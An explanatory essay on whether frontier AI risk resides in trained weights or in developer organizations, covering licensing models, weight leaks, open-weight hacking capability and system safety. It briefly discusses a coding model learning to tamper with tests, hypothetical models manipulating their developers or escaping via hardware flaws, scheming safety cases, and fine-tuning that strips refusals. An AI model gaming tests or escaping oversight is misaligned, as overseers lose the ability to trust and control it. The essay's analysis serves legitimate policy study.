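# Whether frontier AI risk resides in the model or in the organization that develops it

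## Frontier models, their developers, and two ways to license them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build them, and people use them to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities could help someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon, and some researchers fear that a future model could escape human control. Lawmakers who want to reduce these dangers have to decide what to regulate, and that depends on where the danger comes from. A model is a set of computer files, and a stolen copy runs just as well as the original, which is a reason to regulate models. One reason to regulate companies is that a careless company can cause harm even with a model it never releases, for example by giving it wide access to the company's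 own computers and not checking what it does there.

"Frontier" has two meanings in this debate. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in October 2023, distinguish models at or beyond the current cutting edge from models above some threshold of riskiness. Under the first meaning, a model stops being frontier as better ones appear, while a fixed threshold of riskiness eventually includes models far behind the state of the art. The first meaning is closer to ordinary usage. In that sense, a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is the firm that trains such a model and decides how to test, secure and use it.

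### From training data to release

Developers, and the data workers they hire, first collect text, computer code, images and other material, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and filter the collection, in some cases taking out examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In the next stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the data to a neural network, a mathematical structure of many simple units joined by connections. An algorithm adjusts the strength of those connections whenever the network makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer controls pretraining, although some developers run it on chips owned by a separate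 computing company.

A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that represent the strengths of the connections in its neural network. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model. Anyone who can read the model's files can copy them.

Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. In post-training, the developer changes the weights further to make the model a usable assistant or improve its performance at some kind of work. One method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others, using either human preferences or an automatic check of whether mathematics or code is correct. Developers usually alternate between these methods and tests until they are satisfied with the results. The developer controls this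 stage too, and here it also chooses what counts as good behaviour. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company aims post-training at the values it set out in a document called Claude's constitution. It also uses outside workers to compare answers and to attack the models in tests. Since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models bigger.

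A model needs other software around it to become a product. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Some of the added software, called scaffolding, makes the model more capable by giving it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. Scaffolding can turn a program that answers questions into an agent that carries out a task over many steps. Other software acts as a safeguard. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single set of weights in two forms. The public received Fable 5, which came with classifiers, programs that detect requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Whoever runs the weights decides what software to put around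 them, and at this stage that is normally still the developer.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, often before or without public release. Anthropic's examples of internal work with Mythos 5 are fairly mundane and include translating the prompts for a safety evaluation and adding an optional setting to two coding tools. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues noted in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that such use blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it. The developer fully controls internal deployment, and outsiders know little about it.

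Most people use a frontier model as a service, through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Customers choose what to ask and what to build, and some developers let them fine-tune a model on their own data. The developer keeps the weights, so it can monitor use, add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it. It can also limit the service to selected customers. In April 2026, Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because of a large increase in capabilities, and supplied it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company was still limiting access this way at the start of September, with Fable 5.1 on general sale and Mythos 5.1 open only to vetted partners.

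Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Each person who has a copy then controls it. The developer cannot recall it, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it without being monitored. Theft and leaks have the same effect without the developer's consent. Anderljung and colleagues recount that Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them in February 2023, and that within about a week users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms.

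### Approving a model and licensing a firm

A hazard is something able to cause harm, such as a model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm, given the people and systems exposed to the hazard and the safeguards in place. A bottle of bleach is a hazard in any kitchen, but the risk is higher where a small child can reach it.

Under per-model approval, nobody may train, use or release a given model until an authority has cleared it. Drug regulation works this way, since a company may not sell a new medicine until it has been properly tested, and approval of one drug does not carry over to the next. A firm licence allows a company to carry on frontier development as long as it meets continuing conditions, and the authority can withdraw the licence. Banks are licensed this way and do not need fresh permission for every loan, but they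 can lose the right to do business.

Either kind of license can be required before release as well as at release. In the United States, test flights of an experimental aircraft require a special certificate, long before the design reaches a customer. The equivalent for AI would be permission to begin a training run or to use a new model internally.

A law must also settle who has to obey it. The trigger is the fact that brings someone under the law, and the duty is what the law then requires. A US business with more than ten employees generally has to keep logs of injuries at work; the headcount is the trigger and keeping the logs is the duty. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, list four kinds of trigger that could pick out AI developers:

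- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees
- the cost of building the model, including its training compute, which is the number of calculations that training takes
- properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities
- the model's impact, such as how many businesses use it

Laws and proposals up to early 2025 relied mainly on training compute.

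In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) treat what triggers a law and what duties it imposes as separate choices. Each can concern either models or firms, in any combination, so a law with a trigger about models can impose duties about firms. The table gives an invented rule for each combination, some of them adapted from possibilities the paper mentions.

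| | Duty about the model | Duty about the firm's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger: a fact about a model** | A model above a set amount of training compute must pass safety tests before release | A firm that has trained one such model must screen all its staff for possible saboteurs |
| **Trigger: a fact about the firm** | A firm that spends above a set amount on AI research must publish, for each public model, a document on how it should behave | A firm that spends above that amount must appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board |

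### The artifact view and the organization view

On the artifact view, the main hazards are in the trained model and go wherever its weights go. The most important fact about a frontier model is what it can do, and a copy can do the same things whether the developer, a customer or a foreign intelligence service holds it. The developer matters a great deal, but mainly because it makes the weights and so has the first chance to test them, secure them or decline to release them. People who take this view can agree that some laboratories are more careful than others. They would add that care is necessary because of what the model can do, and that a laboratory's care stops protecting anyone once the weights are outside its control.

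On the organization view, the main hazards arise from what the developer keeps doing, whichever models it has at the time. The firm continually decides what to train and how, which results to investigate, what access to give its models inside the company, whom to hire and how well to guard its research secrets. People who take this view can agree that a stolen model is dangerous, but they would describe the theft as a failure of the firm's security and would expect such a firm to have other failures that examining the model could not reveal.

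The best-known early case for rules centred on models is *Frontier AI Regulation*, published by Anderljung and colleagues in July 2023. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. A few months later, Toner and Fist called it the main existing paper proposing frontier AI regulation (Fist was one of the 24). Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model by its potential for dangerous capabilities, and they discuss requiring a government licence to deploy such a model widely and perhaps another to develop it. They compare the deployment licence to drug approval. They consider licensing justified only for the riskiest activities and possibly excessive for the models of 2023.

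Their proposal is less focused on models than its reputation suggests. They say a development licence could require a firm to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Most of these requirements concern the firm's conduct. They add in a footnote that, at either stage, a government could license the activity or the entity carrying it out.

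In 2024 California came close to enacting rules centred on models. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, applied to developers of "covered models". An early version defined these chiefly by training compute, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The final bill also required developers to take reasonable care against "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and allowed the attorney general to sue a developer whose breach of its duties caused one. Although the type of model determined whether the bill applied, developers did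 not have to wait for an authority to approve each model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, reported that concerns about which models it covered were prominent in the decision.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan are the main advocates of rules centred on firms. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published their paper in July 2025; Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House's science and technology office. They want the law to cover large AI developers as such, because they think models change too quickly, and capture too little of the risk, to be a good basis for coverage. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave room for rules about models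 within such a scheme. They take no position on how strict its duties should be, and mention options ranging from simple disclosure to the operating licences and continuous inspection used for nuclear power stations. Licensing firms would fit within their framework, but they do not call for it.

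## What it means for a risk to reside in a model or an organization

People who disagree about whether a risk resides in the model or in the developer may be answering different questions. Where a risk "resides" can mean what causes the hazard, what carries it from place to place, or who can best reduce it. With malaria, for example, a parasite causes the disease, mosquitoes carry it between people, and families can prevent much of it by sleeping under treated nets.

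### Cause, carrier and point of control

An organization can cause a hazard that resides in the model. Suppose a developer trains a coding model by rewarding it whenever its programs pass a set of automatic tests, and nobody checks how they pass. The model may learn to tamper with the tests. The developer's choice of reward caused this behavior, but the behavior is now in the model's weights. A customer who runs the model gets the same behavior, and the developer cannot remove it by dismissing the engineers who chose the reward.

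The carrier of a hazard is whatever has to move for the hazard to move. It is often the model's weights, but it can be the firm. Suppose a company gives every model it builds the administrator passwords to its servers. When the company replaces one model with another, the new one gets the same passwords. If the company sells a copy of the old model to a firm with stricter security habits, the passwords do not go with the copy.

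The point of control is the person or organization best placed to reduce the risk, who may have had no part in causing it. For example, language models can write persuasive phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A model gains this ability through training, and the ability is stored in its weights. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that the best defences are email scanners and blacklists of web addresses. The companies that run these defences need not be involved in building models.

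In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) describe the legal principle of the "least-cost avoider", under which liability for a harm should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply and effectively. They also show that it can be hard to agree on who that is. If an AI system produces plausible but false medical information and a user relies on it, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company offering the system could have added warnings, the platform that spread the information could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it.

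William Haddon, a physician and pioneer of injury prevention, argued that countermeasures should go wherever they will most reduce future losses, regardless of which causes were most important. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, endorses his argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). If Haddon was right, even a complete account of a hazard's causes would not be enough for a legislature to decide whom to regulate.

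The artifact view is mainly about what carries a risk, while the organization view is mainly about what causes it. Both can be true of the same hazard, as they are of the coding model that tampers with tests. Neither establishes who is in a position to control the hazard, which a law has to get right.

### The substitution test

One way to compare the two views is the substitution test, which considers how much the risk would change if a different organization took over the same weights, and how much it would change if the original organization received different weights. Something close to this happened when Anthropic released one set of weights as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different safeguards and customers.

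The next table uses invented figures for expected yearly harm, in millions of dollars. Expected yearly harm is the damage from each possible accident or attack multiplied by its probability in a year, summed over all of them. For example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster adds $1 million.

| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1 | 2 |
| Strong model | 4 | 40 |

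Expected harm is 1 for a careful firm with a weak model and 40 for a careless firm with a strong one, a rise of 39. If the firm acquires the strong model first, harm goes from 1 to 4, then to 40 when the firm becomes careless. The model accounts for 3 of the rise and the firm for 36. If the firm becomes careless first, harm goes from 1 to 2, then to 40 when it acquires the strong model. In that case the firm accounts for 1 and the model for 38.

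| Order of the changes | Rise due to the model | Rise due to the firm | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, then firm | 3 | 36 | 39 |
| Firm, then model | 38 | 1 | 39 |

Both calculations are correct. The strong model alone adds 3 and carelessness alone adds 1, which leaves 35 that appears only when the two are combined. There is no unique way to divide that 35 between them. If a strong model in a careless firm caused harm of 5 instead, the model would account for 3 and the firm for 1, whichever was changed first. In the table, however, the two interact, because carelessness doubles the harm from the weak model and multiplies the harm from the strong one by ten.

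Averaging the two orders gives one figure for the model, 20.5, and one for the firm, 18.5. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide costs among partners. It is reasonable for that purpose but a poor guide to action. A regulator who relied on it would expect to save 20.5 by taking the strong model away from a careful firm, but would save only 3.

Biologists have the same difficulty with genes and environment. In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Northcott notes wide agreement that it makes no sense to give either particular credit in a single case, although one may account for more of the variation across a population. For AI, the answer across a population depends on which cases one compares. In the invented table, harm ranges from 4 to 40 among developers with strong models, and the firms account for all of the difference. In a careless firm whose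 models improve over several years, harm rises from 2 to 40 entirely because of the models. Comparing rival laboratories in the same year will therefore tend to favour the organization view, and comparing new models with old ones the artifact view.

It still makes sense to ask which change would reduce harm most from the current situation, and at what cost. If a careless firm has a strong model, making the firm careful prevents $36 million a year in harm, and switching it to the weak model prevents $38 million. Suppose care costs $10 million a year in staff and security, while giving up the strong model costs $30 million a year in lost benefits. Care then brings a net gain of $26 million, compared with $8 million for the weak model. Once the firm is careful, switching to the weak model would prevent only $3 million more in harm, at the same $30 million cost. If care cost $35 million instead,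 its net gain would fall to $1 million and the weak model would be the better choice.

Real cases are harder, partly because developers make the weights that the test treats as separate from them. The coding model would keep tampering with tests under any new owner, so the test would attribute the habit to the model, even though the developer's choice of reward produced it. The result depends on when someone applies the test, because before training the firm can still decide nearly everything about the future model.

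It can also be unclear what counts as the model. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) about whether a model could scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the safety case did not specify whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffolding, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The company said the case applied to internal deployment, but did not fully describe which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or under what oversight. Without those details, nobody could say what a substitution test should keep the same and what it should change.

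### The argument that safety depends on context

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, published their essay in March 2024. They hold that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by looking at a model alone. Their argument about misuse has four steps:

1. Whether a model's output does harm usually depends on what someone does with it.
2. The model does not receive the information that would distinguish a harmful use from a harmless one, because a person with bad intentions can leave it out.
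3. Without that information, the model can prevent the harmful use only by refusing harmless ones as well.
4. Defences against misuse must therefore lie mainly outside the model.

A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, but a real colleague could send the same message. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the sender doesn't have to show the model. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email would be to prevent it from writing emails at all, which would also rule out honest marketing.

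The essay's other examples work in the same way. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of not helping. Someone running a disinformation campaign can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. This matters because, according to research cited in the essay, true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

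Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument applies less strongly to other failures, such as bias, accidents and reward hacking (when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted). They also allow exceptions within misuse, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They think it is important to train models to refuse requests for such material.

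The first step is hard to dispute for most misuse. Curl and Rozenshtein also think that harms are rarely independent of context, because the same abilities serve good and bad ends. For example, detailed knowledge of virology could help someone make a weapon or speed up work on a vaccine.

The claim that the model lacks the relevant information is weaker, because someone else can supply it. According to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), a safety system that infers a user's purpose from the conversation is easy to fool, because the user chooses what to tell it. The paper proposes checking facts that are harder to fake, such as identity, institutional membership or a government certificate. A virologist with a confirmed university post could then get an answer that an anonymous user could not. But a company or public body has to do the checking, so the proposal supports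 the view that a model cannot judge misuse on its own.

The size of the task also affects how much evidence a model has about the user's purpose. A model that writes one email has very little. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves raise the possibility of an AI system that automates a whole cyberattack by scanning social media profiles, writing the phishing email, taking over an account, extracting information and hiding the traces. A model that did all of this in one session would have plenty of evidence. The attacker could respond by dividing the work among several accounts or models, each of which would again receive only a harmless-looking piece. The second step is therefore strongest for short requests and for attackers who try to hide what they are doing.

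### Why some safeguards still belong in the model

In May 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to the essay with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought the essay made several important points and some incorrect ones. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself, while other measures belong in the surrounding system or in the way people deploy it. In his view, finding the best place to intervene takes skill and care, and ruling out either kind of measure in advance does not help.

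This does not refute the claims about context and missing information, but O'Keefe makes the stronger argument about what follows from them. A correction to the original essay helps show why. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule. A reader persuaded them that these images fit the rule, because the model has no information about whether the person pictured has consented and so can refuse them only by refusing all intimate images. Even so, they call a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile trade-off that many developers make, and say that developers can try to enforce it in the model, at least when they keep control of the weights.

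A model that lacks the context can still be a good place to intervene if the harm prevented matters more than the uses lost. Refusing to write any emails would fail that test. The result may differ for each kind of misuse, and the general argument about context is not enough to determine it. Justifying the word "mainly" in the fourth step therefore requires evidence about particular harms.

O'Keefe's practical point is more convincing than his title. A change to a model can make people safer without safety being a property of the model. Similarly, a lock on a medicine cabinet protects children, but it doesn't help if someone has left the pills on the table.

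*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) distinguishes three ways a developer can limit what a model can do: control the training data, alter the weights or the model's internal representations, or put guardrails around its inputs, outputs and actions. Each fails in different ways when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them. Unlike the other two, guardrails in separate software do not automatically go with the weights when someone copies or steals the model.

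Researchers can still learn a lot from studying models, even under Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model do harm, to get early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They also recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. This is half of a substitution test, because it changes the model while keeping its surroundings the same.

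The marginal risk from open models can change as models improve. A 2024 assessment reported a low marginal risk from open models that find software vulnerabilities automatically. Two years later, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its capabilities. An assessment based on 2024 models provides little evidence about the marginal risk from models like that one.

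### Safety as a property of whole systems

The idea that safety depends on context is much older than language models. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson distinguishes safety from reliability. A valve's reliability is the probability that it will meet its specification over a given time and under given conditions, and an engineer can measure this without knowing which plant the valve will go into. Whether the valve is safe depends on how it works with the rest of the plant. Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how the parts of a system interact and no part has it alone. A gun fired in an empty desert may be both reliable and safe, but the same gun fired in a crowded shopping mall is unsafe, even though it is just as reliable.

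In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. It reused software from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, where the same code had no dangerous effects because separate hardware prevented overdoses. Leveson (2026) adds in *Safety-III* that hospitals had used the Therac-25 hundreds of times before an overdose occurred, so a long record of safe use did not prove that the machine was safe.

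Leveson also describes a hospital case in which a nurse did not give a patient a drug needed before surgery. Similar operations had never required the drug, but this procedure was new to the hospital and nobody had told the nurse about the change. The usual handover between doctor and nurse did not cover the drug, and the electronic record did not specify who should give it. Everyone thought someone else was giving it. Investigators looked at the whole system only after the third such incident. A conventional inquiry might have named the nurse's omission as the root cause and left the handover and the record unchanged.

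*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies this approach to AI and argues that people can design safety into systems but never solely into AI models. Dobbe was responding to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which he thought focused too much on technical fixes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further and dismisses claims about a component's safety outside a context of use as "merely technical artifice".

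If safety is a property of whole systems, a developer cannot show that a model is safe by testing the weights alone. It also has to describe who will use the model, and with what access and safeguards. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs limits on its force. In a factory, it mainly endangers the workers who service it, and the best precaution may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start.

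Engineers sometimes assess a part without knowing where it will go. The car industry has a standard that allows this, but McDermid and colleagues found such an assessment difficult even for an electric motor. It has to cover every arrangement a car might have, such as one motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors driving only the rear wheels. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

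A component can still have dangerous features of its own. A gun can fire a bullet in a desert or a mall, and people can measure that ability in either place. The disagreement is partly about what "hazard" means. Leveson uses it for a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss, so by her definition a component cannot be a hazard by itself. If a hazard is instead something able to cause harm, a model's ability to break into computers is one, and the risk it poses depends on the surrounding system. This second definition is enough to support the artifact view's claim about carriers.

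Leveson also argues that safety "must be controlled at the system level", a line from her book quoted in the blog post *System safety engineering* (2014). Control at that level can still involve changing a part. In *Safety-III* she discusses hospital tubes that staff can connect wrongly, for example by attaching a feeding tube to one meant for medicine. Rules and training reduce such mistakes, but a better solution is to make tubes that do not fit together, even though the danger arises from how the tubes, the staff and the patient interact. O'Keefe makes the same kind of point about models.

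Leveson's thesis gives no special support to the organization view either. A developer is also one part of a larger system, so a careful developer does not guarantee safety any more than a reliable valve does. For example, a careful laboratory might sell a well-tested model to a hospital that connects it to the wrong records.

### Users, defenders and the developer

A risk that does not lie in the model may lie with someone other than the developer. Curl and Rozenshtein list seven kinds of actor that a law could target: chip makers, cloud computing companies, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications, platforms that support or distribute them, and end users. For unpredictable failures such as invented facts, they think developers and deployers may be best placed to invest in prevention. For deliberate misuse, the least-cost avoider may be the user, who chose to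 do harm. But courts often cannot reach an anonymous or foreign attacker, so a government may have to act through someone it can reach, such as a supplier of computing power.

Developers still control some of the defences outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to detect misuse afterwards than to build a model that prevents it, because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account and may also have evidence of an actual attack. Developers can monitor for misuse this way when they serve their models through an API, and Narayanan and Kapoor would require the same of anyone who hosts a model, including an open model that another company trained. By contrast, email providers are the ones who scan email, and viewers often have to check whether a video is genuine. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that the expertise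 needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that develop AI models.

Developers may also have little reason to look for some kinds of misuse. If a company found that its model was useful to hackers and could not prevent this, it would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that people could use for attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outside groups to lead red teaming. They also believe that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from beneficial ones. Developers could have this duty even where an email provider or a hospital is better placed to prevent the harm.

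The developer shapes more of the context in which a model operates before release than after. Korzekwa (2023) argued in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that advanced AI could cause serious harm during development and testing, for example by manipulating the people working on it or exploiting hardware flaws to reach outside systems. During internal deployment, the developer's staff are also the users, and outside defenders may not know the model exists.

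## The case that the danger lies in the trained weights

A developer can do very little about copies of its model that other people hold. The artifact view starts from this fact, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. The weights hold the model's dangerous capabilities.
2. Copies of the weights are cheap, and nobody can recall them.
3. A copy works without its maker.
4. Whoever holds a copy can change it and strip its safeguards.

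If all four are true, the hazard remains even after the developer's promises, policies or licence end. A firm might promise to watch for misuse, and a government might withdraw the firm's licence for breaking that promise. Neither measure affects a copy on someone else's computer, because both work through the firm. This argument covers only the hazard, and the risk could still fall, for instance if software companies repaired the flaws that the model could exploit.

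### What the weights contain

If training stores capabilities in the weights, two models that differ only in their training data should differ in what they can do. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text per model (a token is a word or part of one). One model learned from the whole collection. For the others, the researchers first removed documents on subjects that could help someone make a biological weapon. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a technical list, and in one version a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the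 computing power used for training.

The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions that experts had written on subjects such as virology as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would get 46 per cent of the original questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each option separately. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The models had the same design and the same amount of training, so the difference in knowledge came from the training text, which shaped the weights.

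A model can also use dangerous information that is not in its weights. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. The researchers point out that a person with the same tool could find them too, so the model would probably add little.

Facts are easier to leave out of training data than skills. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced a model called GLM-5.3 under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The word "emergent" suggests that the model became good at hacking as a by-product of learning to program. A developer could hardly remove the material behind that ability without making the model worse at ordinary programming, which is a large part of what customers pay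 for. A user also could not restore the skill by pasting a page of text into a prompt. The first premise is therefore stronger for hacking than for biological facts.

### Copying, leaks and theft

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The parameters are the numbers that make up the model's weights. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Copying such a model costs almost nothing compared with developing it.

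Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates an irreversible risk of misuse. The developer can correct the model only by publishing a new version, and people who prefer the old one can keep it.

Weights can also leak. The LLaMA leak of 2023 began with people to whom Meta had given access. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Neither model was the most capable of its day, and neither leak involved breaking into the developer's computers.

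A few months later, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, published *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They concentrated on weights because a thief who takes them gets the product of the developer's data, computing power and research without paying for any of these. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and described five levels of security, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They judged that no developer could yet reach the top level, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The report covers what attackers could do, so it is evidence that weights were exposed to theft, but it does not measure how often thefts succeed. Successful thefts are hard to count because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

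By 2026 attackers had less need to steal a model to get strong hacking ability. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software by itself, an ability Anthropic had first seen in Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview's weights private and limited which customers could use the model, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, but the US government and the research group Epoch AI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model with the strongest hacking ability.

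People who hold the organization view can object that weights do not escape by themselves. Open release is a decision, and theft usually exploits a weakness in a firm's security, so they attribute both to the organization. Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 gives them some support, because the company delayed releasing the weights, citing safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed a release for safety reasons, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

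The objection is right about the cause, but it applies only until the weights are released. Z.ai said that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A person who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring. On the substitution test, if Z.ai had replaced its whole management or gone out of business after the release, it would have made no difference to what existing copies could do.

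The objection still matters in practice because the developer has the last effective control before the weights are released or stolen. Someone who accepts all four premises therefore has good reason to want rules about a firm's security and release decisions.

### Running a copy without its maker

AISI's work illustrates the third premise. Its staff assessed two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, without using the companies' paid services, so neither company could have stopped the tests by closing an account.

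One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Other suppliers' prices may differ. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the models would do worse against a well-guarded company.

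One objection to the third premise is that weights are harmless until someone supplies computing power and skill. The largest models do need so much hardware that few individuals own enough. Holding Kimi K3 at two bytes per number would take 40 Nvidia H200s, which are data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. The compressed form would take about 10.

But an attacker can rent the hardware. The company that owns the chips could watch for misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose, but an attacker could look for a company that chose not to. The need for expensive hardware also declines over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year. If that continues, a capability that now needs a data centre will run on a home computer about a year after it first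 appears.

The model itself supplies some of the skill an attack requires. Lee (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox web browser at roughly $1,000 each, work that otherwise takes a trained security researcher. Experts set up the experiment, so it does not show that a beginner could have done the same.

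One skilled person can also remove a model's safeguards and post the result, so that others need only download it. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. The need for computing power and skill limits how many people can misuse a model in its first months and how many attacks they can run at once, but it delays the danger more than it prevents it.

### Changing a copy and removing its safeguards

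Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company tested how much harm a determined attacker could do with them (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch. They then retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as this attacker might, using OpenAI's own training software.

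The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while it kept its performance on tests such as a set of graduate-level science questions. This is strong evidence for the part of the fourth premise about safeguards, because a modest amount of further training undid the refusal behavior that OpenAI had used its latest methods to teach.

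The researchers next tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" on its scale of dangerous capability. In biology, a model rated "High" could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

The biology training combined specialist questions with practice using a web browser. It raised the model's scores considerably, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On a set of tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

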